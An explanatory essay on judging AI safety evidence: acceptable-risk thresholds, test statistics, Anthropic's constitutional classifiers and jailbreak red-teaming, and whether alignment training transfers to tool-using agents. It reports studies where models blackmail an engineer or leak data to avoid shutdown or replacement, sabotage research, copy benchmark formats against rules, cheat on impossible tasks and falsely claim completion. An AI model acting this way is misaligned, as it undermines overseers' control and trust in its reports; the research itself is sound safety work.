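OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, similarly requires the remaining risk to be within "acceptable levels", allowing for "appropriate safety margins". OpenAI also sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but its *Preparedness Framework* doesn't give the values.

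Anthropic addresses its recommendations to the whole industry and says it can't commit to following all of them alone. For its own models, it promises to explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around capability levels at which a model may pose severe risks. The phrase in the table comes from Google DeepMind's (2025) description of how it assesses risk. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, general release requires a structured argument that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes much of the latest version but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

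These frameworks give numbers for the severity of harm and for some capability thresholds, but not for how likely a harm may acceptably be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI's governance framework covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or \$1 billion of damage. Anthropic's capability threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress. An outsider still can't learn whether OpenAI would accept a 1% chance of severe harm or only a 0.001% chance.

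*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't mention a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so its standard may change.

One reasonable defence of vague wording is that a company shouldn't promise a number it can't measure. An early version of Anthropic's policy included a numerical safety margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer", meant to keep testing ahead of growth in the models. In 2024 Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the margin and that its methods could not give confident predictions of this kind. It then changed the policy. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, assessed the 2026 rewrite of the policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI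 considers it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but it fears that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The defence is strongest for catastrophes. It does not justify a company withholding the rate it would accept for failures it already measures, such as attacks that get past a filter.

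Risk ratings given in words can leave the size of a change unclear. For example, Anthropic's overall rating of the risk from misalignment rose from "very low" for its model Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. The risk would have risen a hundredfold if "very low" meant a chance of 1 in 100,000 and "low" meant 1 in 1,000. But if the two terms covered neighbouring ranges, the risk might hardly have changed, or Anthropic might only have become less certain about it.

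The rating has few automatic consequences. The main text of version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force from July 2026, doesn't define these words or require the company to delay a model or add safeguards when the rating changes from one to the other. Anthropic must still publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and assess the remaining risk in its regular reports. A higher rating should therefore lead to a fuller explanation, but Anthropic decides whether it also leads to stronger safeguards. A company could make such ratings more useful by stating in advance what range of probabilities each word covers and what it will do when a model receives that rating.

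### What a clean test result can support

Suppose a developer does choose a number. It then needs enough tests to support the claim that its system meets it. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

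A developer that wants to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, according to what statisticians call the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in that many trials.

| Failure rate to support | Clean trials needed | Failures at that rate with a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 a day |
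| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 in about three years |

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 allows about 100 failures a day in a product used a million times a day. That may be acceptable if each failure is a clumsy sentence, but clearly not if each is a deleted database. If one failure occurs in $n$ trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about $4.7/n$, so the developer needs about 47,000 trials to meet the 1 in 10,000 standard, instead of the 30,000 needed with no failures.

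Testing alone is not a practical way to show that a failure rate is very low. An aircraft would have to fly for 3 billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, to provide enough evidence that it meets the aviation limit. Engineers instead test components separately and calculate how likely several are to fail together.

An AI developer can do something similar with a monitor. Suppose its model handles a million tasks a day and the developer will accept one irreversible failure a month, or 1 in 30 million tasks. Showing this by testing the model alone would take 90 million trials without a failure. If a monitor stops 99% of failures, the model itself may fail once in 300,000 tasks, which takes about 900,000 failure-free trials to show. To support the 99% figure, the developer also needs to test the monitor on about 300 varied failures, and the monitor must catch them all. This is still a lot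 of work, but it is more realistic than running 90 million trials. The calculation assumes that the monitor catches the model's actual failures at least as reliably as those in the test. That may not hold if the two systems had similar training, because they may share blind spots.

### Untested tasks and long runs

The rule of three only covers the kinds of task in the test. Suppose 30,000 clean trials support a failure rate of at most 0.01%, but 1% of real tasks are of a kind that the developer never tested. The results put no limit on how often the system fails at those, so in the worst case it fails every time. The bound for all real use is then

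$$R_Q \le 0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.0101,$$

or about 1%, a hundred times the original figure. At a million tasks a day, the bound allows about 10,100 failures instead of 100.

This figure is the lowest bound the tests can support rather than a forecast, since the system is unlikely to fail at every unfamiliar task. Relatively few extra trials can lower it. If the developer runs 300 trials of the untested kind without a failure, the bound for that kind falls to 1% and the overall bound to about 0.02%. The overall bound holds with at least 90% confidence, because the bounds for the familiar and untested kinds could each be wrong 5% of the time. Running another 30,000 trials of the familiar kinds instead would barely lower the overall bound. It is harder to find out which tasks make up the untested 1%.

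Developers also have to be clear about whether a failure rate applies to an action or a whole task. An agent might take 2,000 actions in one long run. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{2000} \approx 0.18.$$

A failure rate that looks excellent for single actions therefore leads to a failure in almost one run in five. To bring the rate for whole runs down to 1 in 10,000, the agent would have to fail no more than about once in 20 million actions.

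The 18% depends on the failures being independent. They may instead be concentrated in a few bad runs, for example because the agent misunderstands its instructions at the start and then gets everything wrong. In the extreme case, every action fails in 1 run in 10,000 and none fail in the rest. The failure rate per action is the same, but only 0.01% of runs go wrong. The share of runs with a failure can't exceed 20%, which is 2,000 times 1 in 10,000. The developer can't tell from the rate per action where the share falls between 0.01% and 20%, so it should test whole runs.

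The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent, and test sets often violate this assumption. A developer may produce 30,000 tests by varying the names and dates in 300 basic scenarios. If the model handles one version of a scenario well, it will probably handle the others well, so the extra versions add little information. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of versions of each scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With 100 versions and a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 trials count as about 2,750 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. If all versions of a scenario always give the same result, the trials count as only 300.

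Other assumptions are just as easy to break. The tests have to resemble real use, and the model must not change between the test and the release. Whoever scores the tests has to recognise every failure. If they miss half, the bound on the failure rate doubles. And if a developer finds a failure, trains the model to avoid it and runs the same tests again, a result with no failures mainly shows that the fix worked on those tests.

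Failures may not be independent during real use either. An average of 100 failures a day could mean about 100 every day, or none on most days and thousands on the few days when a popular website changes its layout. The second pattern is harder to notice in advance and may overwhelm the people who have to fix the resulting problems.

The calculation is least reliable when someone is trying to make the system fail. Ordinary users come across failures by accident, but attackers search for them, repeat what works and tell others about it. An attacker may use the same weakness every time, even if random testing would hit it only once in a million tries.

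### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* are a safeguard against such attackers. They are separate AI models that check users' messages and the main model's answers, and block exchanges in which the user appears to be seeking help with certain weapons. Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. They then used a language model to generate many examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. The classifier that checks answers runs while the main model is still writing, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

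*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports attack success, wrongful refusals and computing power, which all matter in deciding whether its safeguard is good enough. In an automated test with 10,000 artificial attack prompts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The protected model's refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher, and it took 23.7% more computing power to run.

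Whether 4.4% is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts ($0.956^{16} \approx 0.49$ is the chance that all 16 fail). Real attempts are not independent, since a question that fails in one form may fail in most others. A company can also close an attacker's account after the first few attempts. Still, a safeguard that fails 4.4% of the time would offer little protection if attackers could keep trying without consequence.

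The researchers also paid people to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method of getting the model to answer most of a list of forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found one that produced answers about as detailed as an unprotected model's. However, they were attacking an early version of the system, which refused far too many harmless requests for ordinary use. The low refusal rate comes from a later version, so the two results don't show that one system achieved both.

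*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor, which checks exchanges in two stages. A *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that uses the main model's internal activity as input, checks every exchange with little extra computation. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The second classifier needs more computing power, but most exchanges are harmless, so it rarely runs. The whole system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the researchers' baseline, a single classifier.

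The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. At a million requests a day, this would be 500 refusals, some of which were presumably correct. Attackers found fewer serious weaknesses per thousand attempts in this system than in the other versions the researchers compared. The 4.4% from the earlier automated test is a different measure, so comparing the two results can't show how much the system improved.

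The standard for a successful attack was also demanding. An attacker had to find a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and none did. Good answers to only seven questions would not have counted. This standard may be right for a weapon that requires every step to work, but it would be too lenient on the safeguards if a single answer could do serious harm.

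Anthropic first applied the classifiers to a narrow domain: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For models that could significantly help people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises in its 2026 policy to use classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", with exemptions for trusted users. Because this standard is based on a fixed earlier system, it can't weaken gradually with each release. But it sets no maximum rate of successful attacks and no limit on wrongful refusals.

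The refusal rate is probably low partly because the domain is narrow. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. In cybersecurity, legitimate users are much harder to tell apart from attackers, because defenders look for the same software weaknesses. A classifier that blocked as many attacks there might refuse far more legitimate work.

Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses, for models that could help experts develop entirely new chemical or biological weapons. More of the people asking such advanced questions will be scientists doing legitimate research, so the refusal rate for ordinary traffic may be a poor guide to how often the classifiers would block their requests.

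## Testing whether an alignment technique carries over to a new domain

Anthropic's classifiers protect one narrow domain, and good results there are weak evidence that the same method would work in cybersecurity. A developer that wants to rely on an alignment technique in a new domain needs to know whether the technique *transfers*, meaning whether it also works outside the domain where it was tested. Testing from scratch in every new domain is expensive because each one takes tens of thousands of trials, and nobody can run trials on tasks that users haven't thought of yet. Evidence about transfer helps the developer decide which old results it can still rely on and where it needs new ones.

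Good results in the training domain don't show that a technique will carry over to a new one, because a model can learn different lessons from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, demonstrated this with preferences about cheese. They trained two copies of a small language model on documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One set attributed the preferences to affordability and the other to pro-American values. Both copies then received identical training on conversations about cheese. A test about cheese would not have revealed that the first copy now also preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, or that the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

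### Holding out a whole domain

To test for transfer, the developer divides its tasks into domains and sets at least one domain aside. It measures how often the original model fails in each domain, trains the model with the technique on the remaining domains, and then measures again. If failures also become rarer in the domain it set aside, the technique has affected kinds of task that were not in its training examples.

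The developer has to keep the whole test domain out of training. If it held out a random tenth of the tasks from each domain, every test task would have very similar tasks in the training data. The held-out domain should also differ from the training domains in the same way the proposed use does. For example, if a coding agent is about to get network access, the developer should hold out the tasks that involve a network, because it would learn little from holding out a programming language.

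A developer with six domains can train six times, each time leaving out a different domain and testing on it. This gives six estimates of transfer instead of one. The estimates only cover domains like those six, so the developer still has to argue that the next one is similar.

### From chat to tool use

Many developers are now moving from chat to work with tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give reasons to doubt that good behaviour survives this change. They criticise tests in which a model reads a few sentences about a situation and says what it would do, for example whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid being replaced. Instead of this question, a real agent would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a list of files and a cheerful email about an upgrade, and would have to work out from these that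 it was about to be replaced. It could also run code, whereas the model in the test can only say yes or no.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think current alignment training has the same weakness as the tests. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the harmlessness training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. This had worked well enough while people mostly used the models for chat. But when researchers staged situations in which a model worked on its own with tools, it sometimes took seriously unethical actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

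The researchers considered three explanations for the misbehaviour. The training in good behaviour might have rewarded it by accident, or the training in other skills might have had a bad side effect. They favour the third explanation, that the safety training didn't cover some situations. In those situations, the model would fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction, and continue the prompt as if it were a dramatic story about an AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail or similar test scenarios.

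The researchers also point out that alignment kept improving during later reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts. This is weaker evidence than the stories because the experiment used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it can't rule out that training in other skills did some damage.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations like those in the test. They generated *honeypots*, staged scenarios in which the model can reach its goal by unethical means, and trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not use those means. Averaged over three honeypot tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime), misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then produced better examples by giving the model that wrote them extra instructions about ethics and openness, and removed those instructions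 before training. The new transcripts contained more reasoning about why the unethical action was wrong. Training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

The next dataset, "difficult advice", contained conversations that looked quite unlike the test. In them, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, without tools and with nothing at stake for the model itself. This dataset worked as well as the largest honeypot dataset and used one 28th as much text. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated audit.

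Training on chat can therefore carry over to tool use, but the result depends heavily on the quality of the examples. In the last step of preparing the advice data, a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, close to the original 22%. A developer that knew only that a model had received "ethics training in chat" could not have predicted which result it would get.

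The experiments also show how a test can lose its value when developers train on similar cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on the honeypots. Its blackmail rate was near zero, about the same as that of Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. But in situations very different from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

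Opus 4.5's rate was 0% on these tests, but the tests cover only a few scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues say that the result does not guarantee safety elsewhere. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since described leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers while working as agents.

### Keeping the held-out test independent

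A held-out domain stops being independent once people use it to choose between methods. Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their training data on the same honeypot tests. When many versions are compared, part of the best one's score is usually luck, so the result on the broader audit is better evidence of transfer than the 1% on the honeypot tests. The researchers did avoid the common problem of testing models on scenarios they had already read about, because the models had learned from text collected before Anthropic published the scenarios.

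Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, separated the roles of their tests more strictly. They had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and invented facts. For each failure, the agents tried to improve a small model's results on three to five benchmarks. The researchers kept a further benchmark on a part of the system that the agents could not reach.

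For their final tests, the researchers took the leading methods for each failure and picked the one that did best on the hidden benchmark. Because they had used that benchmark to choose a method, they needed another test. They ran Petri, an auditing tool that stages multi-turn conversations to draw out bad behaviour, and did not use its results to select anything.

The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The selected methods also did better than the untrained models in the Petri audits for almost every failure and conversation length. However, when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result did not generalise. This supports using several training domains as well as a held-out one.

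The scoring rule also made it hard for a method to hide a weak result. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

$$c = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{score before}}.$$

They then combined a method's scores on the $k$ benchmarks with a geometric mean, $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_k)^{1/k}$, and gave the method zero if it failed to improve the result on any benchmark. Suppose a method achieves 80% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and 1% on a third. The ordinary average is 54%, but the geometric mean is only 19%.

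Keeping the test strictly separate matters because anyone rewarded for a score may start to optimize for the test. In 10 of 1,601 attempts, the agents created training data that copied a benchmark's format, which the rules forbade. None of these 10 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it was meant to fix.

In a follow-up experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The trained model scored 65% on a Petri audit, against 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had used the Petri score to choose between its methods, so the experiment shows that it could raise the score on a test it knew about. This is much weaker evidence of transfer than the main experiment provides.

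### Comparing the same model with and without the technique

A held-out test can show that a model improved in a new domain without showing that the technique caused the improvement. Anthropic changed several parts of its training between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the difference between the two models can't be attributed to any one change. To isolate a technique's effect, the developer starts with two copies of the same model, gives them identical training except for the technique, and runs the same tests on both. Because training involves chance, the developer should repeat the whole comparison several times.

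Li and colleagues did this for a technique that teaches a model the reasons behind its rules. Before the usual fine-tuning, they trained the model on documents that discussed its *model spec*, a written description of how it should behave. The fine-tuning used simple conversations, each with one question and one answer. In the test, the model worked as a company's email agent, encountered information that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger.

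Combining the documents with fine-tuning reduced unethical actions from 68% to 5% in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, averaged over four training runs. Neither part alone brought the rates nearly as low. Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning but without the documents, based on an existing method called *deliberative alignment*, left the rate at 48% in Qwen2.5-32B and 14% in Qwen3-32B. This technique therefore transferred much better in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen2.5-32B, even though the models are the same size, so a developer shouldn't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

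With much more fine-tuning data, both approaches brought Qwen3-32B close to zero. The test was then too easy to distinguish them, and the researchers say harder tests are needed.

A comparison of this kind has to measure useful work as well as harm, or a model that does nothing will get the best score. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested agents on 2,787 groups of cases designed to measure both. No system reliably both completed authorised work and blocked covert harm. With an add-on that corrects their reasoning, agents completed more authorised work in all ten set-ups. They blocked covert harm at least as well as before in eight of the set-ups, but less well in the other two.

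Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, also measured both. In their method, a model writes its own training tasks from a model spec and judges its own answers. They applied it to Qwen 3.6-27B, which generated 14,274 prompts about ethical dilemmas, in pairs that differed in one important fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action. All the training used single questions and answers, but two of the four safety tests had the model act as an agent with tools.

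Zhang and colleagues ran the original and the trained model twice, once with the model reasoning in writing before it acted and once without. The table shows results for the version trained by imitating its own best answers. All scores are out of 100, and lower is better except in the last row.

| Test | Original, with reasoning | Trained, with reasoning | Original, no reasoning | Trained, no reasoning |
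|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical actions by an email agent facing replacement | 79.1 | 3.8 | 84.0 | 38.4 |
| Pursuit of power-seeking aims | 56.6 | 19.7 | 17.1 | 6.6 |
| Carrying out harmful requests with tools | 22.6 | 14.8 | 22.4 | 9.5 |
| Completing harmless versions of those requests | 76.6 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 66.4 |

With reasoning on, the training removed 95% of the unethical actions in the email test but only about a third of the compliance with harmful requests. Both tests involve tools and were outside the training data. A developer that had used only the email test as its held-out domain would have greatly overestimated how well the technique transfers.

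Turning the reasoning off made the email agent ten times as likely to act unethically, although it was still much safer than the original model. A business might turn reasoning off to save time and money without realising that it was losing much of the protection. The lower score for harmful requests without reasoning is limited evidence of safety, because the model also completed fewer harmless tasks.

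Some variants of the method improved results in one domain but worsened them in another. When Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only for following the general spec, the power-seeking score fell from 56.6 to 43.4, but the score for carrying out harmful requests rose from 22.6 to 26.7. When they used a spec with no principles about being helpful, the model misbehaved least, but its score on harmless tasks fell to 66.8.

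One reason for caution about these results is that the model judged its own training answers, so training could reinforce a mistaken reading of the spec. Another is that the researchers didn't test whether the model behaved better because it recognised it was being evaluated.

### Changing one condition at a time

A with-and-without comparison shows whether a technique works under one set of conditions. To find where it stops working, the developer can keep the task and the model the same and change one condition at a time. For the coding agent's proposed two-day run, the developer might test the same type of work for 30 minutes, two hours, eight hours and two days. It could then return to 30 minutes and add one tool at a time. To vary the stakes, it could have the agent delete files first from a scratch folder and then from what appears to be a customer's database.

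Cartagena and Teixeira built their experiment on this principle, using three sets of instructions that differed only in a few sentences at the end. They also suspected that naming a tool in a request might prompt the model to use it, so they wrote a second version of each request that described only the goal. Changing the closing sentences of the instructions was enough to cause the large swing in GPT-5.2's behaviour, and even in the steadiest model it moved the share of runs without forbidden calls by 21 percentage points. A developer that tests a single set of instructions may therefore get a result that applies to few of its customers.

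Each run was short, so it was possible to test every combination of six domains, nine scenarios, three sets of instructions, two wordings, six models and three levels of enforcement. With three repetitions of each combination, this came to 17,496 runs. If each run took two days, they would take about 96 years of running time. For long tasks, a developer can therefore test only a few changes, one at a time.

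The design also requires changing only one thing at a time. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to their chat exercises, though the tools were never useful for the task, and left the users' requests unchanged. The model then improved faster on the honeypot tests, but they had also made the general instructions more varied and complex, so the experiment can't show how much the tool descriptions contributed.

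Such comparisons can show that a condition matters without explaining why. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* suggests that tools led to more violations because training on text controls what a model writes but does not directly control which tools it chooses. The difficult-advice experiment is evidence against a complete separation between writing and action, because training on written advice alone greatly reduced harmful actions. It seems more likely that the two are connected and that ordinary refusal training makes poor use of the connection.

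Run length is the hardest condition to study this way because each data point takes so long to collect. Short tests can also mislead, as OpenAI learned from its long-running model. OpenAI advises that an evaluation should reflect the length of real runs as well as their content.

### Later training and more capable models

Developers usually keep training a model after applying an alignment technique, and they may apply the same technique to a more capable successor. In both cases they need to check whether the effect is still there.

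*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested the first case and found that agents kept 84% of their gain in safety after further training to make them more helpful. The researchers had expected this further training to undo the safety training, as earlier work had found for chat. The result is encouraging, but a small loss can still matter if safety training had made failures rare. If a technique cut failures from 10% to 0.5% and later training undid 16% of the gain, the rate would return to about 2%, four times what the developer had measured. The developer should therefore test the final model, even if the model did well at an earlier stage.

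Chen and colleagues tested the second case by applying their selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used to develop them. The methods still worked, which is good evidence that they don't depend on a quirk of one small model. But the original models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, so the larger ones had at most about 33 billion. The training runs were also short, and the researchers did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

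Larger models also aren't necessarily more capable in the ways that matter for safety. A technique might work equally well on models of several sizes because none of them can find a way round a restriction. If the next model can, the trend across the earlier ones is of little use in predicting whether the technique will work on it. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic saw improvements in every model it applied their techniques to, starting with Opus 4.5, but that they have no systematic evidence of how the techniques scale.

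A developer can check whether a technique becomes less effective by repeating its test on three or more models of increasing capability. If the technique removes 95%, 90% and then 80% of failures, the decline is a clear warning that it may work even less well on the next model. If the figure stays at 95%, the developer has a reason to try the technique on the next model, but should rerun the tests there before relying on it.

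### Evaluating the training process

In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes going further and testing the process that produces models instead of any single model. He uses "process" to mean the human-written program that trains and aligns a model. He presented this as an idea for discussion and said there was no paper on it yet.

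The developer would build many simulated environments, each with its own artificial training data, simulated people and rule for what counts as failure, such as an AI taking control. The environments could be very different. For example, one might produce a model that plays chess, and another might be set on Mars. The developer would run the whole training process in each environment, then let the simulation continue to see the long-term consequences. Doing this in the real world would be unsafe because a serious failure may be irreversible.

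If the environments are drawn at random from a larger collection, the rule of three applies to them as it does to test tasks. The developer would need about 300 complete training runs without a failure to support a failure rate below 1% in further environments from the same collection. Kalai acknowledges that the proposal is expensive, and this many runs is clearly impractical for the largest models. A 1% chance of failure would also be far too high if the failure were catastrophic.

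More fundamentally, the real world isn't a random draw from a set of simulations. Kalai wants the simulations to be varied enough that the real world could plausibly be one of them, but nobody can prove that they are varied enough. He argues that a wide range of imperfect simulations would still be better than one. If a developer tests a model in a single simulation and gets an important detail wrong, the test guarantees nothing, while a varied set is more likely to include the problem that the single simulation missed.

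Simple versions of the idea are already practical. A developer can repeat its training several times with different random starting points, as Li and colleagues did, to see whether a good result was luck. It can also apply the same method to several models and several kinds of failure, as Chen and colleagues did. The developer would learn much more about the method this way than from further tests of one finished model, although these repetitions involve much less variety than Kalai has in mind.

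### Why the worst held-out domain should decide

Suppose a technique cuts the failure rate from 10% to 0.5% in the domains where the developer trained and tested it, and from 8% to 4% in a held-out domain. If nine tenths of the test tasks come from the familiar domains, the overall rate falls from 9.8% to

$$0.9 \times 0.5\% + 0.1 \times 4\% = 0.85\%.$$

The developer could truthfully announce that the technique prevents 91% of failures. In the held-out domain, it prevents only half of them.

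The figure of 0.85% depends on the mix of tasks in the test. The developer could lower it to 0.54% by making 99% of the tasks familiar, without making the system any safer. If a share $w$ of real tasks belongs to the held-out domain, the failure rate in use is

$$R = 0.5\% + 3.5\% \times w.$$

| Share of real use in the held-out domain | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85% |
| 30% | 1.55% |
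| 50% | 2.25% |
| 100% | 4% |

If the developer has set a limit of 1%, the average failure rate meets it only while the held-out domain makes up less than a seventh of real use. The average looks acceptable at first but exceeds the limit as people start to use the system more for the new kind of work. For customers who use it only for that work, the failure rate is 4% from the first day.

The held-out result is also the better guide to untested domains, because the technique had no training examples from any of them or from the held-out domain. The 0.5% comes from domains where it did have examples. The developer should therefore expect a failure rate closer to 4% in the next unfamiliar domain, and it could easily be higher. If several domains are held out, the worst result gives some idea of how badly transfer can fail.

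Researchers apply the same reasoning to image classifiers and similar systems. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group of cases, alongside the average. Worst-group accuracy indicates how a method would perform if most cases in real use came from the hardest group.

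One weakness of the rule is that, with many small domains, the worst result may be mostly bad luck. If the true failure rate is 2% in each of 20 domains and the developer runs 100 tests in each, there is about a 65% chance that at least one domain will show a rate of 5% or more. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) recommends averaging over the worst few groups, such as the worst three, to get a more stable figure. A developer can also retest the worst domain on new tasks to check whether the problem is real.

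Small samples also make the comparison before and after training less certain. If the developer in the example ran 200 held-out tasks each time, it saw 16 failures before training and 8 after. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the technique had no effect on those tasks. The true failure rate after training could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The developer should run more held-out tests before concluding even that the technique halves the failure rate.

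The list may also leave out the domain where the technique works worst. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) points out that the groups a model serves badly are hard to define in advance, since they may depend on several characteristics at once. Its method looks for the worst result among all subgroups above a chosen size. This can reveal a combination in the developer's data on which the model performs poorly, such as long tasks in one programming language, but it can't find a kind of task that the data leave out.

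A stronger objection is that the rule is too cautious, since a tester can always invent a domain in which a system does badly. The developer can reasonably restrict the list to domains that the proposed use might include. It should also set a separate limit on the failure rate for each domain, because failures do more harm in some domains than in others. The domain with the highest failure rate therefore isn't always the one that should stop a release.

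The evidence is still good enough to adopt the technique. It lowers the failure rate from 8% to 4%, which makes the system safer if people already use it in the held-out domain. But 4% is too high to extend the system's use to that domain under a limit of 1%. The developer could keep the system to familiar domains, or add a monitor that stops at least three quarters of the remaining failures.

The developer could also train the model on the held-out domain. If the failure rate there then falls to 0.5%, the developer will have fixed the problem it knew about. But that domain is no longer held out, so the developer will need a new one to test whether the technique transfers any better than before.

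## Judging a method on tasks whose results people cannot check

A held-out test only works if somebody can tell which results are failures. Leaked records and wrong refunds are easy to recognise as failures. It is much harder to judge a model's long argument about whether its successor is safe, because experts may disagree about the argument or all overlook the same mistake. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

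Nobody can measure the failure rate on such tasks directly. Suppose graders recognise only a share $d$ of the failures in a test. If they see none in $n$ independent trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the true failure rate of about

$$p \le \frac{3}{n\,d}.$$

With 30,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 if the graders recognise every failure and 1 in 1,000 if they recognise a tenth of them. If they recognise none, the result puts no limit on the failure rate. Running more trials doesn't reveal $d$, the share of failures the graders recognise, because they would overlook the same kinds of failure again.

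Training can also change $d$, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when developers train a model on human approval, the remaining errors will mostly be the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes errors in 10% of its tasks and reviewers catch 80% of them, so the measured failure rate is 8%. If training then removes nine tenths of the errors that reviewers catch and none of the others, the measured rate falls to 0.8%, but the true rate is 2.8%. Reviewers now catch only 29% of errors, so a developer that still assumed they caught 80% would estimate the true rate at 1%.

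Developers therefore have to test methods for overseeing a model on tasks where they know the answers, then extrapolate to tasks where nobody knows the answers. In each test, they hide the answers from the overseer and measure how often the overseer is right. The study of such methods is called *scalable oversight*. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes them as ways for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one reliably.

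Impossible tasks are one simple source of known answers, because any claim to have completed them must be false. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder, so these rates are probably higher than on ordinary work, but the tasks that people can't check are often hard too.

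### Sandwiching

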